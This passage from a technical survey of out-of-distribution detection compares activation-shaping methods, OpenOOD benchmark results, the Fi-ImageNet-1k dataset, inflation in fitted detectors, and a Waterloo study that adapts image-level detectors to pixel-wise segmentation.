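| ASH-S | 74.6% | 84.4% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 89.7% | 35.1% |
| SCALE | 77.2% | 85.3% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 90.4% | 34.0% |

ASH-S and SCALE nearly solve the iNaturalist and texture tests for this network. SCALE gains less on SSB-hard, five points, but the other methods gain less than three.

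### Where scaling breaks down

Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observe that many detectors perform worse when moved to another architecture. Guglielmo and Masana attribute part of this problem to the distribution of activations.

They first checked SCALE's assumption on OpenOOD's four standard combinations of dataset and network, where every network sets negative activations to zero. The ratio of mean to standard deviation was higher for familiar images in only one of the four. In the other three, pruning separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than scaling did over a wide range of percentiles, so the best operation depends on the dataset, the network and the chosen percentile.

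ReAct's premise that the largest activations are higher for OOD images than for familiar ones does not hold everywhere either. It holds for the ImageNet ResNet-50, but for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 the largest activations are lower for OOD images, which may explain why clipping helped so little on CIFAR-10. They are also lower, on average, for the ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100 and on 200 of ImageNet's classes.

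Scaling has a more basic problem in networks whose penultimate features can be negative. A network that ends in a ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, has Qₚ ≤ Q, so r is at least 1 and SCALE always amplifies. Eight of the ten accurate ImageNet models that Guglielmo and Masana list have no such guarantee. Suppose three feature vectors share the large values 4 and 3 but differ in the rest:

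| Features | Q | Qₚ | r | Factor eʳ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 2, 1) | 10 | 7 | 1.43 | 4.17 |
| (4, 3, −3, −3.5) | 0.5 | 7 | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| (4, 3, −4, −5) | −2 | 7 | −0.29 | 0.75 |

The factor now depends mostly on how much the negative values cancel the positive ones, so it no longer measures how concentrated the activations are. For the last vector, it shrinks the features.

### Ranked Activation Shift

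Guglielmo and Masana's own method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), replaces the activations with a fixed set of values. It works as follows:

1. Sort the penultimate activations of each ID training image from largest to smallest.
2. Average these sorted lists over the images. This gives a reference profile μ, in which μ₁ is the typical largest activation, μ₂ the typical second largest, and so on.
3. For a new image, replace its largest activation with μ₁, its second largest with μ₂, and continue to the smallest, leaving every unit in its place.
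4. Compute the logits from the new features and score them by energy.

With the profile (3, 2, 1, 0), the features (0.5, 6, 0.1, 5) become (1, 3, 0, 2). All images then have the same set of activation values, so their feature vectors have the same norm. They differ only in how the units are ranked, and the energy score measures how well that ranking fits the weights of the known classes. RAS thus discards the strength of the features, although the energy score was meant to use the overall size of the logits. It has no percentile to tune and makes no assumption about the sign of the activations.

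The next table gives the mean AUROC and, after the slash, the mean FPR95. The last five rows are for networks trained on the full ImageNet. Guglielmo and Masana set the other shaping methods to their best settings, found with held-out OOD data.

| Network | Energy | ReAct | ASH-S | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90.0 / 48.2 | 89.3 / 51.1 | 82.9 / 77.5 | 85.2 / 71.8 | 90.2 / 40.2 |
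| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.2 / 56.3 | 80.5 / 54.9 | 81.5 / 54.3 | 81.3 / 54.6 | 82.1 / 52.3 |
| ResNet-18, 200 ImageNet classes | 87.5 / 45.0 | 88.1 / 42.1 | 90.5 / 38.2 | 90.3 / 38.9 | 89.5 / 36.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.0 / 50.5 | 87.2 / 42.5 | 89.7 / 35.1 | 90.4 / 34.0 | 86.6 / 40.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8 / 72.3 | 84.3 / 49.0 | 56.2 / 81.2 | 59.1 / 79.7 | 83.8 / 46.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 69.4 / 83.0 | 77.9 / 69.5 | 32.6 / 97.6 | 60.1 / 84.3 | 83.3 / 46.3 |
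| ConvNeXt-Base | 59.4 / 93.3 | 80.9 / 64.1 | 26.9 / 99.7 | 65.2 / 76.5 | 84.9 / 45.3 |
| Vision Transformer, ViT-B/16 | 72.4 / 88.5 | 79.1 / 66.2 | 22.7 / 98.7 | 68.6 / 89.5 | 81.5 / 55.2 |

The last four networks don't rectify their penultimate features. ASH-S falls to an AUROC of 23% on the Vision Transformer, so unfamiliar images usually get higher confidence scores than familiar ones. SCALE is also weak on all four, although it still beats plain energy on ConvNeXt-Base. ReAct performs much better because clipping large values doesn't depend on a ratio of sums.

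Guglielmo and Masana's claim that RAS beats the other shaping methods everywhere except on the ResNet-50 holds for FPR95 but not for AUROC. By AUROC, ASH-S and SCALE also beat RAS on the 200-class network, and ReAct is slightly ahead of it on EfficientNet. RAS changed classification accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points and took 6% longer to run than the energy score.

To find out what produces the gain, they tested one version that only lowers activations above the profile and another that only raises those below it. Each improved the mean AUROC on all four standard combinations, so suppressing large activations is only part of the effect. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, lowering alone gained 2.0 points, raising alone gained 2.2, and the full method gained 2.9. On CIFAR-10, lowering alone gained 1.5 points, but the full method gained only 0.2.

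The main change was that the scores became less spread out. On the 200-class network, the gap between the mean log-sum-exps of familiar and unfamiliar images shrank from 5.5 to 3.6. But the standard deviation fell from 4.6 to 2.0 for familiar images and from 2.2 to 1.6 for unfamiliar ones, so the two groups overlapped less.

This may be why RAS does not help the MSP, which does not depend on the overall level of the logits. In Guglielmo and Masana's detailed results, RAS lowered the MSP's mean AUROC by about one point on all four standard combinations, although they write that it improves performance whichever score follows it. RAS raised the AUROC of GEN, the generalised entropy score, on all four. It also improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance, and did so more than Müller and Hein's scaling to unit length. For a CIFAR-100 network, FPR95 was 79.5% with the plain distance, 72.9%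 with unit-length features and 50.0% with RAS.

AdaSCALE, a recent variant of SCALE, shows that scaling can work on unrectified features. It sets the percentile for each image based on how much the largest activations change when the image changes slightly, which takes an extra backward pass. In Guglielmo and Masana's comparison, the better of its two versions had a higher AUROC than RAS on seven of the eight networks, including the Vision Transformer, but RAS had a lower FPR95 on six.

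On the Vision Transformer, the logit scores performed worse than the MSP before shaping. Mean AUROC was 81.0% for the MSP, 77.5% for the maximum logit and 72.4% for energy, whereas on the ResNet-50 both logit scores beat the MSP by more than two points. RAS raised the energy score's AUROC on the Transformer to 81.5%, barely above the MSP's, but the improvement in FPR95 was larger, at 55.2% against the MSP's 63.8%. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 87.2% without any shaping.

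## How the image-level detectors compare on large benchmarks

Most of the results so far come from papers that proposed a detector and chose their own networks, OOD images and tuning data. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the tests in more than 100 recent conference papers and found no consistent pairing of ID and OOD datasets. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, runs nearly 40 methods, including post-hoc detectors, training methods and data augmentation, under the same conditions.

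### The OpenOOD tests

| Training data | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | OOD validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, house numbers, Textures, Places365 | 20 other TinyImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | The same four | The same 20 classes |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | A held-out part of OpenImage-O |

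ImageNet-200 contains 200 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, so experiments on it take less compute. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K. NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images.

Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images whose content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They chose each detector's settings on the validation images and used them for every test set. They also kept the classes of any outlier images used in training separate from the test classes. The first version of OpenOOD let the two sets of classes overlap, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

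### How the early leaders fared

The first table gives the mean AUROC on the near-OOD sets and, after the slash, on the far-OOD sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 79.9 / 79.3 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
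| Mahalanobis, several layers | 60.4 / 73.9 | 46.3 / 66.0 | 54.3 / 69.3 | 49.7 / 67.5 |
| Confidence branch | 89.8 / 92.9 | 71.6 / 68.9 | 79.1 / 90.4 | 70.7 / 83.9 |
| Generalized ODIN | 89.1 / 95.5 | 77.2 / 85.7 | 77.3 / 92.3 | 70.8 / 85.5 |

ODIN does worse than the MSP on near-OOD images for all four training sets, although it does better on far-OOD images for three of them. The Mahalanobis distance scores below the MSP in every column. Its multi-layer version had an AUROC of 99.1% on house numbers in the original paper, but here it averages 73.9% on the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 and is no better than guessing on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K. The original paper fitted the layer weights on images from the same source as the test images. In OpenOOD the validation images come from a single collection, so weights fitted to them must also work on digits, textures and scenes. This difference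 probably explains much of the drop.

The two trained scores do well on CIFAR-10 but do worse than the MSP on near-OOD images for the other three training sets. Generalized ODIN still does well on far-OOD images, which fits the earlier finding that it responds strongly to a change of style.

False-alarm rates on near-OOD tests are high even for the better scores. *OODD* (2025), which follows the OpenOOD setup, lists FPR95 values for ImageNet-200. When the threshold catches 95% of the near-OOD images, the MSP also flags 54.8% of the familiar images, the energy score 60.2%, ODIN 66.8% and the Mahalanobis distance 79.1%. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet and is not the same dataset as TinyImageNet, which also has 200 classes.

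### No method leads everywhere

Later methods improve on these results, but none of them does so on every dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 82.6 / 88.1 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
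| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 81.9 / 92.3 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| RotPred (trained) | 92.7 / 96.6 | 76.4 / 88.4 | 81.6 / 92.6 | 76.5 / 90.0 |
| Outlier exposure (trained) | 94.8 / 96.0 | 88.3 / 81.4 | 84.8 / 89.0 | – |

ASH has the best results here on ImageNet-1K but is nearly 13 points below the MSP on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10. KNN shows the opposite pattern. RotPred, which trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated, is among the best methods on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training methods do better on small datasets and post-hoc detectors on large ones. They suggest that the training methods may need larger networks or longer training, but they did not test this.

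Outlier exposure beats the energy score by about seven points on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100. Its outlier images came from TinyImageNet-like classes, and TinyImageNet is one of the two near-OOD test sets. On the far-OOD sets for ImageNet-200, outlier exposure does worse than the MSP. The outlier images therefore seem to help mainly when the test images resemble them.

On ImageNet-1K, ASH improves on the MSP by 10.5 points for far-OOD images but only 2.2 for near-OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that near-OOD detection is harder, and that researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data.

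Some methods are also much slower than others. For batches of 200 images, the MSP, the maximum logit and ReAct add little to the classifier's running time, while KNN and OpenOOD's version of ASH can take orders of magnitude longer. KNN also has to store training features, which takes memory and could expose information about the training images to an attacker.

### The network and its training recipe

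The tables use ResNet-18 for the three smaller training sets and ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues also tested two Transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, whose ImageNet accuracy is about five points higher than the ResNet-50's. Zhang and colleagues found no clear overall improvement in detection, although they had expected one. As in Guglielmo and Masana's tests, ReAct and ASH did considerably worse on the Transformers than on the ResNet, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did better.

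Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, found the same sensitivity across 11 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. The energy score's AUROC ranged from 52.5% to 90.4% and averaged 75.8%, below the MSP's 82.0%.

How a network is trained can change the detectors' ranking even when the architecture stays the same. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with several kinds of augmentation, which alters the training images to make them more varied. StyleAugment changes their artistic style, AugMix blends each image with altered copies of itself, PixMix mixes images to create new inputs, and RegMixup trains on both clean and mixed images. The table gives near-OOD AUROCs on ImageNet-1K.

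| Training | Accuracy | MSP | ReAct | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 76.0% | 77.4% | 78.2% |
| StyleAugment | 74.7% | 75.8% | 76.7% | 78.2% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 77.5% | 79.9% | 82.2% |
| PixMix | 77.4% | 76.9% | 79.1% | 78.9% |
| RegMixup | 76.7% | 77.0% | 77.7% | 78.5% |

AugMix raises accuracy by 1.4 points and ASH's near-OOD AUROC by 4.0. PixMix reaches almost the same accuracy but raises ASH's near-OOD AUROC by only 0.7 points, which leaves ASH slightly behind ReAct. PixMix also lowers ASH's far-OOD AUROC from 95.7% to 92.2%. StyleAugment lowers accuracy by 1.5 points but doesn't affect ASH's near-OOD result.

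The effect of a training recipe also depends on the dataset. On ImageNet-200, RegMixup raises accuracy from 86.4% to 87.3% and the MSP's near-OOD AUROC by 0.8 points, but it lowers ASH's by 3.0 points. A more accurate classifier can therefore detect OOD inputs better or worse, depending on the detection score used.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that augmentation makes the network rely less on accidental patterns, such as high-frequency detail, that OOD images may share with in-distribution images. This could explain AugMix's gain with ASH but not, by itself, why RegMixup helps one score and harms another.

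A small experiment on a different task, estimating age from a photograph of a face, shows how unreliable the choice of detector can be. Zhang and colleagues tested whether three scores could detect images of textures and scenes given to an age-estimation network. The scores need no adaptation because the network computes its estimate from softmax probabilities for ages 0 to 100.

| OOD images | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
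|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 58.4% | 59.6% | 45.3% |
| Scenes | 39.7% | 41.5% | 63.7% |

At least one score beats guessing on each dataset, which they read as evidence that the scores carry over to new tasks. But the scores that work on textures rank scenes the wrong way round, while the energy score works on scenes and ranks textures the wrong way round. Someone without labelled examples would not know which score to use.

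### Familiar objects that look different

The standard tests use ordinary ImageNet photographs as the in-distribution images. OpenOOD's full-spectrum setting adds covariate-shifted images of the same classes, such as a blurry photo of a dog, which the detector must also accept.

| Detector, ImageNet-1K | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
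| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

GradNorm computes its score from the gradients of the last layer's weights, and SHE compares an image's features with a stored template for each class. GradNorm, SHE and the MSP all lose at least 10 points on near-OOD images, and the MSP drops from first place to last.

The AUROC for the combined familiar images is the average of the AUROCs for the ordinary and the shifted ones, weighted by the number of images in each group. If half of them were shifted, the MSP's near-OOD AUROC for the shifted images alone would be 2 × 60.8 − 76.0 = 45.6%. The MSP would then give a shifted image of a known class a lower confidence score than an ordinary photograph of an unknown class more often than not.

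Zhang and colleagues regard this as a failure because people would not call a blurry dog an unknown kind of object, and because a system that withholds flagged predictions would lose correct answers. The second reason holds only in part. The classifier's accuracy is only 54.4% on the combined images, against 76.2% on ordinary ones, so many of the shifted images that a detector flags are ones the classifier gets wrong. Jaeger and colleagues' objection that OOD tests penalise a detector for flagging classification errors therefore applies here too.

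MOS, a training method that first sorts the classes into groups, dropped the least, from 72.9% to 66.2% on near-OOD images. Augmentation also helped. AugMix raised SHE's full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result, but made no difference on far-OOD images.

### Known objects in the OOD sets

All these scores are valid only if the OOD images contain no object of a known class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked the OOD datasets commonly used with ImageNet and found such objects in them, in some cases in over half of the images. They built NINCO as a cleaner alternative.

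Such errors can make a good detector look bad. If half the images in an OOD set actually show known classes, a perfect detector will score them like in-distribution images, which gives an AUROC of 50% on that half. It will rank all the true OOD images correctly, which gives 100% on the other half. Its measured AUROC is then 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 100% = 75%. A worse detector that flags the mislabelled images because of their unusual style could get a higher AUROC.

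Other flaws favour particular methods. Zhang and colleagues leave out the shrunken versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN used in the ODIN paper, because the resizing left visible artefacts that a detector can pick up. They also exclude ImageNet-O because its creators chose images that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, which makes the dataset unfairly hard for the MSP on that network.

### OOD images from inside ImageNet

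*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) takes its OOD images from ImageNet's own labelling errors. For example, ImageNet labels a photograph of a Denison barb, a fish outside its thousand classes, as "electric ray". Images from other collections can differ from ImageNet in style as well as content, which may make them easier to detect, whereas those in Fi-ImageNet-1k went through the same selection as the in-distribution images.

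Two annotators independently examined each of 2,597 validation images that an earlier project, ReImageNet, had been unable to assign to any ImageNet class. For each image, they had a description written by a multimodal language model, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and two lists of similar or easily confused classes. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image received a verdict only if all three agreed.

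The result was 655 OOD images showing 522 different concepts. Another 962 images contained an ImageNet object, and 980 remained ambiguous. ReImageNet's annotators had marked 474 of the images as definitely showing no ImageNet class, but the new annotators found an ImageNet object in 197 of those. This suggests that even careful inspection can leave known objects in an OOD set.

Rozumnyi and colleagues then ran 21 post-hoc detectors on eight classifiers. For each of five classifiers, the table shows the best detector and the share of OOD images it accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of ID images. Accuracy is measured against the corrected labels.

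| Classifier | Accuracy | OOD images accepted | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.9% | 80.2% | Relative Mahalanobis, unit length |
| SwinV2-B | 89.2% | 73.3% | NAC, based on neuron activations |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.3% | 69.0% | Mahalanobis++ |
| EVA02-L | 91.5% | 65.0% | Mahalanobis++ |
| DINOv3-7B, linear classifier | 90.1% | 64.4% | Relative Mahalanobis, unit length |

The best combination still accepts 64.4% of the 655 images, even though Rozumnyi and colleagues picked each winner by its result on this same test. The sampling error on that figure is at most about four points either way. More accurate classifiers tend to do better, but SwinV2-B and ViT-B/16 differ by 4.3 points in the share of images they miss, despite differing by only 0.1 points in accuracy.

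The same EVA02-L classifier does much better on most other sets. These figures again use the best detector for each set and each measure:

| OOD images | Accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% |

Fi-ImageNet-1k is the hardest of the 15 sets in the paper's comparison when measured by FPR95. IN1k-OOD is slightly harder by AUROC, though that set may include known objects.

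Fi-ImageNet-1k is a deliberately narrow test. People had already mistaken each image for an ImageNet class, and 55% of the images show a close relative of that class, such as another breed or species. The 64.4% therefore does not estimate how often a detector would fail on everyday unfamiliar objects. ImageNet's training images probably contain similar mistakes, so the networks may have learned to put some of these concepts in the wrong class.

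### What the 51% figure refers to

According to the paper's abstract, no combination of classifier and detector gets below 51% on this test. The 51% result comes from SigLIP2-g, a vision-language model trained on images and their captions. Unlike the supervised classifiers in the table, it classifies an image by comparing it with the written names of the classes, without any training on ImageNet's labels.

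The detector, NegLabel, adds names of things that are not ID classes. For an image x and a name t, let a(x, t) = exp(cos(x, t)/0.01), where cos is the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for the image and the name. The confidence score is

s(x) = (sum of a over ID names) / (sum of a over ID names + sum of a over negative names).

Suppose one ID name has a cosine of 0.20 with an image, one negative name has 0.22, and all the others are negligible. The negative name's term is exp(2) ≈ 7.4 times as large as the ID name's, so the score is 1/(1 + 7.4) ≈ 0.12 and the detector will probably flag the image. If the negative name were missing from the list, the score would be close to 1.

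The result therefore depends heavily on the negative names, as these figures for SigLIP2-g show:

| Negative names | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|
| None, best of seven other scores | 71.8% |
| Words from WordNet, a dictionary database | 68.9% |
| 500 outlier categories from a language model (EOE) | 64.6% |
| About 20 close relatives of each class, from a language model | 51.3% |
| The last list plus WordNet | 51.2% |
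| The true names of the test concepts | 6.0% |

By default, NegLabel picks WordNet entries that are unlike every ID class name, so it tends to leave out the close relatives that this test contains. A language model supplies many of these when asked for relatives of each class. EOE also adds a penalty to the formula, so its result does not depend on the names alone.

The last row is not a usable detector, because it requires knowing the answers. Rozumnyi and colleagues take its result as evidence that the model's image vectors already contain enough information and that the list of names is the weak point. That is plausible, but the list of true names also has only 522 entries. A list that covered every possible object would contain more wrong matches for familiar images, so its result might not come near 6%.

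### Learning the dataset instead of novelty

Lee and Kang's study deals with the use of OOD data to fit a detector. Researchers usually check such a fit on other images from the same OOD dataset. This shows that the detector has not memorised single images, but the detector may still have learned to recognise that dataset. Lee and Kang measure the difference in four steps:

1. Split the ID images and each OOD dataset into two halves.
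2. Fit the detector on one half of the ID images and one half of an OOD dataset, then test it on the remaining halves.
3. Fit it again on the same ID images, but take the OOD images from all the other datasets. Test it on the same images as before.
4. Subtract the second AUROC from the first, and average the difference over the OOD datasets.

They call this difference the inflation. They tested 11 ImageNet classifiers and six CIFAR-100 architectures, with three training runs for each CIFAR-100 architecture. In the table, "same" means the detector was fitted on the tested OOD dataset, and "new" means it was fitted on other OOD datasets.

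| Fit | CIFAR-100, same | CIFAR-100, new | ImageNet, same | ImageNet, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (VarRatio) | 80.8% | 80.8% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| One constant | 82.3% | 80.8% | 89.9% | 89.4% |
| Linear, 13 summary scores | 85.2% | 80.4% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Linear, all features | 94.5% | 74.7% | 98.9% | 91.7% |

Lee and Kang's reference score, VarRatio, needs no OOD data. It is the log of the smallest Mahalanobis distance to a class minus the log of the variance of the distances to all classes. For CIFAR-100, the linear fit on all features seems to improve on VarRatio by almost 14 points, but on a new dataset it does six points worse than VarRatio. For ImageNet, 2.5 of the 9.8 points of improvement remain on a new dataset, so the fit there does learn something that carries over.

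The difference is larger at a fixed threshold. When the detector accepts 95% of ID images, the CIFAR-100 fit misses 26.2% of OOD images from the dataset it was fitted on and 79.8% of OOD images from a new dataset.

For a linear fit, the inflation has a geometric explanation. Draw an arrow in feature space from the mean of the ID images to the mean of an OOD dataset, and measure lengths and angles after scaling by the covariance, as in the Mahalanobis distance. A fit on that dataset points along its own arrow, while a fit on the others points along their average. If the arrow has length L and makes an angle θ with that average, the two fits separate the groups by L and L · cos θ standard deviations, so the loss is

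L · (1 − cos θ).

With L = 2 and cos θ = 0.4, the separation falls from 2 to 0.8. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, the AUROC then falls from 92% to 71%, but with cos θ = 0.9 it falls only to 90%. Across 274 classifier-input combinations, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured inflation on the corresponding scale.

The angle depends on whether the fit uses information about which class an image is near. Lee and Kang fitted one detector on an image's distances to all the classes in a fixed order, and another on the same distances sorted by size. The sorted list shows how close the nearest class is, but not which class it is. For CIFAR-100, the inflation was 16.8 points with the fixed order and 6.8 with the sorted distances. For example, if one OOD dataset lies near the "clock" class, the fixed-order detector can learn to flag images near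 "clock", which doesn't help it detect a dataset that lies elsewhere.

The number of parameters mattered less. Replacing the linear fit on the 13 summary scores with a neural network of about 140,000 parameters raised the CIFAR-100 result on the dataset used for fitting from 85.2% to 87.6%, but lowered the result on new datasets from 80.4% to 79.8%. Fitting on more OOD datasets reduced the inflation, which was still falling when Lee and Kang had used all their datasets.

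A common practice is to choose a single constant on the validation dataset that OpenOOD designates. Results for the score "smallest distance − α · variance of the distances" support this practice. For CIFAR-100, choosing the weight α on the validation dataset gave an AUROC of 80.74%, compared with 80.73% when α was chosen on the other test datasets. For ImageNet, the figures were 89.40% and 89.41%.

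This comparison is easier to pass than the others. The validation images come from TinyImageNet, one of the six test datasets for CIFAR-100, and from OpenImage-O, one of the five for ImageNet. For the remaining test datasets, both ways of choosing the constant use OOD data from a different source, so there was little inflation to find. When Lee and Kang tuned the same constant on each test dataset itself, the inflation was 1.5 points for CIFAR-100 and 0.5 for ImageNet. Compared with VarRatio, which needs no tuning, the validated constant is only 0.3 points better on ImageNet and is 0.1 points worse on CIFAR-100.

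## The 2019 Waterloo study: image-level detectors applied to pixels

A score for a whole photograph can show that something in it is unfamiliar, but not where. With a good anomaly map, which scores each pixel, a vehicle could slow down or hand control to a safety driver, depending on where the unknown object is. Developers could also use such maps to find unusual images worth labelling. Angus and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada tested whether the detectors that did best on whole images also do best on single pixels.

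The study tested four detectors that had done well on images and did not need too much memory: the MSP, ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance and the confidence branch. It excluded a detector built from an ensemble of classifiers, because segmentation networks are too large to run several at once on a graphics card. For comparison, it included three scores from earlier work on uncertainty.

### A score at every position

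A segmentation network already produces a vector of logits at each pixel, so the softmax scores need no new parts. If z_c(u) is the logit of class c at pixel u, and z*(u) is the largest of them, the score is

S(u; T) = exp(z*(u)/T) / (sum over c of exp(z_c(u)/T)).

At T = 1, this score is the pixel's MSP. A higher T gives ODIN's temperature scaling without its input perturbation. A single forward pass produces the whole map.

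The confidence branch becomes a second output with one value c(u) per pixel. During training, a random half of the pixels can receive hints:

p′(u) = c′(u) · p(u) + (1 − c′(u)) · y(u)

This is DeVries and Taylor's formula applied to each pixel, where c′(u) equals c(u) for pixels in the chosen half and 1 for the others. The loss is also theirs, averaged over all pixels. But Angus and colleagues kept λ, the weight on the penalty for hints, at 0.5 instead of adjusting it during training, which may have weakened the pixel version.

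The Mahalanobis detector changes most. Let h(u) be the penultimate features at location u. The anomaly score is

M(u) = min over c of √((h(u) − μ_c(u))ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (h(u) − μ_c(u))).

Each class has a separate mean μ_c(u) for every location, so "road" just in front of the car can have a different mean from "road" near the horizon. Each class also has a single covariance Σ_c, computed across all locations, whereas Lee and colleagues used one covariance for all classes. This combination beat the alternatives that Angus and colleagues tried in preliminary tests. Its drawback is that some means are estimated from few examples, since training images seldom show sky at the bottom or road at the top.

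Storing a mean for every class and location takes a lot of memory. With 19 classes, 512 features per location and a feature map of 128 by 256 locations, the means contain about 319 million numbers, or 1.3 gigabytes at four bytes each. Angus and colleagues therefore inserted a layer that reduces the 512 features at each location to 32, which would cut the storage for the means to 80 megabytes. Each covariance matrix also shrinks from 262,144 entries to 1,024. But the new layer needs training, so this version of the detector is not strictly post-hoc.

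To put the distances on a scale from 0 to 1, they subtracted the mean distance of the training pixels, divided by the standard deviation and applied a logistic function. They then enlarged the map to the size of the image by interpolation.

The simplest of the three added scores is the entropy of a pixel's class probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. The other two use dropout at test time, which switches off random units so that each run gives a different prediction. VarSum adds up the variance of each class's probability across runs. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

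Suppose one run gives a pixel a 0.9 probability of "road" and another gives 0.1, with the remainder on "car". The average prediction is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69, but each single prediction has an entropy of only 0.33, so the mutual information is 0.37. If both runs had given an even split, the mutual information would be zero, because it measures disagreement between runs and excludes uncertainty that is the same in every run.

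### One altered image for two million scores

ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and the confidence branch can all alter the image slightly before scoring it. For a classifier with one score per image, the gradient of that score gives the direction of the change. In segmentation, each colour value in the image affects the scores of many pixels, and a change that raises one score may lower another. Altering the image separately for each pixel's score would require about two million backward passes and as many altered images.

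Angus and colleagues' formulas therefore add up the gradients of all pixels, which takes one backward pass. For ODIN, the altered image is

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−sum over u of ∇ₓ log S(u; T)).

Let g(u, j) be the rate at which pixel u's log score rises with colour value j. For a small step, the log score of pixel u changes by about

ε · (sum over j of g(u, j) · sign(sum over v of g(v, j))).

With a single score, g(u, j) and the sign always agree, so the change is never negative, but they can disagree when there are many pixels. If raising one colour value increases the log scores of three pixels at a rate of 0.2 each and lowers that of a fourth at a rate of 0.5, the total rises at a rate of 0.1, so the step raises the value and lowers the fourth pixel's score. Road pixels could therefore largely determine the step applied to a small object they surround.

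As printed, the Mahalanobis formula would also increase the distance to the nearest class, whereas Lee and colleagues' step decreases it. The formulas did not affect the results, because Angus and colleagues left the step out of every test. Choosing ε requires OOD images, and they considered this unfair to detectors that have no access to them. Hsu and colleagues later developed a way to choose ε using only familiar images, which would have met that objection.

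ODIN still had an advantage because Angus and colleagues tuned its temperature on held-out OOD images, using the same ten candidate values as Liang and colleagues. The other detectors had no such tuning. "ODIN" in this study therefore means a softmax with a tuned temperature.

### Networks and the cost of changing them

Angus and colleagues used two segmentation networks, PSPNet with a ResNet feature extractor and DeepLabV3+ with the larger Xception. They trained both on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from European cities with 19 evaluation classes. The usual accuracy measure is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the number of its pixels that the network labels correctly, divided by the number that either the network or the true labels assign to that class. The mIoU is the average over all classes.

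| Network | Unmodified | With 32-feature layer | With dropout | With confidence branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | 67.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| DeepLabV3+ | 79.3% | – | 72.5% | 76.6% |

Angus and colleagues describe the losses in mIoU as slight, at most 2.4% for PSPNet and 8.6% for DeepLabV3+. These are relative figures, and the 8.6% amounts to 6.8 percentage points, a large loss for a safety feature. MSP, ODIN and entropy do not reduce mIoU because they use the unmodified network.

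The entry for the Mahalanobis detector on DeepLabV3+ is missing because the detector needed too much memory, even with the smaller features. The study therefore cannot show whether the detector would have kept its rank on the more accurate network.

The Waterloo study's PSPNet was also weaker than it could have been. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, used a pre-trained PSPNet that reached an mIoU of 82.5% on the Cityscapes validation images, about 15 points higher. Differences between the two networks in the Waterloo study may therefore reflect both their architectures and how well each was trained.

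### Test images and the MaxIoU metric

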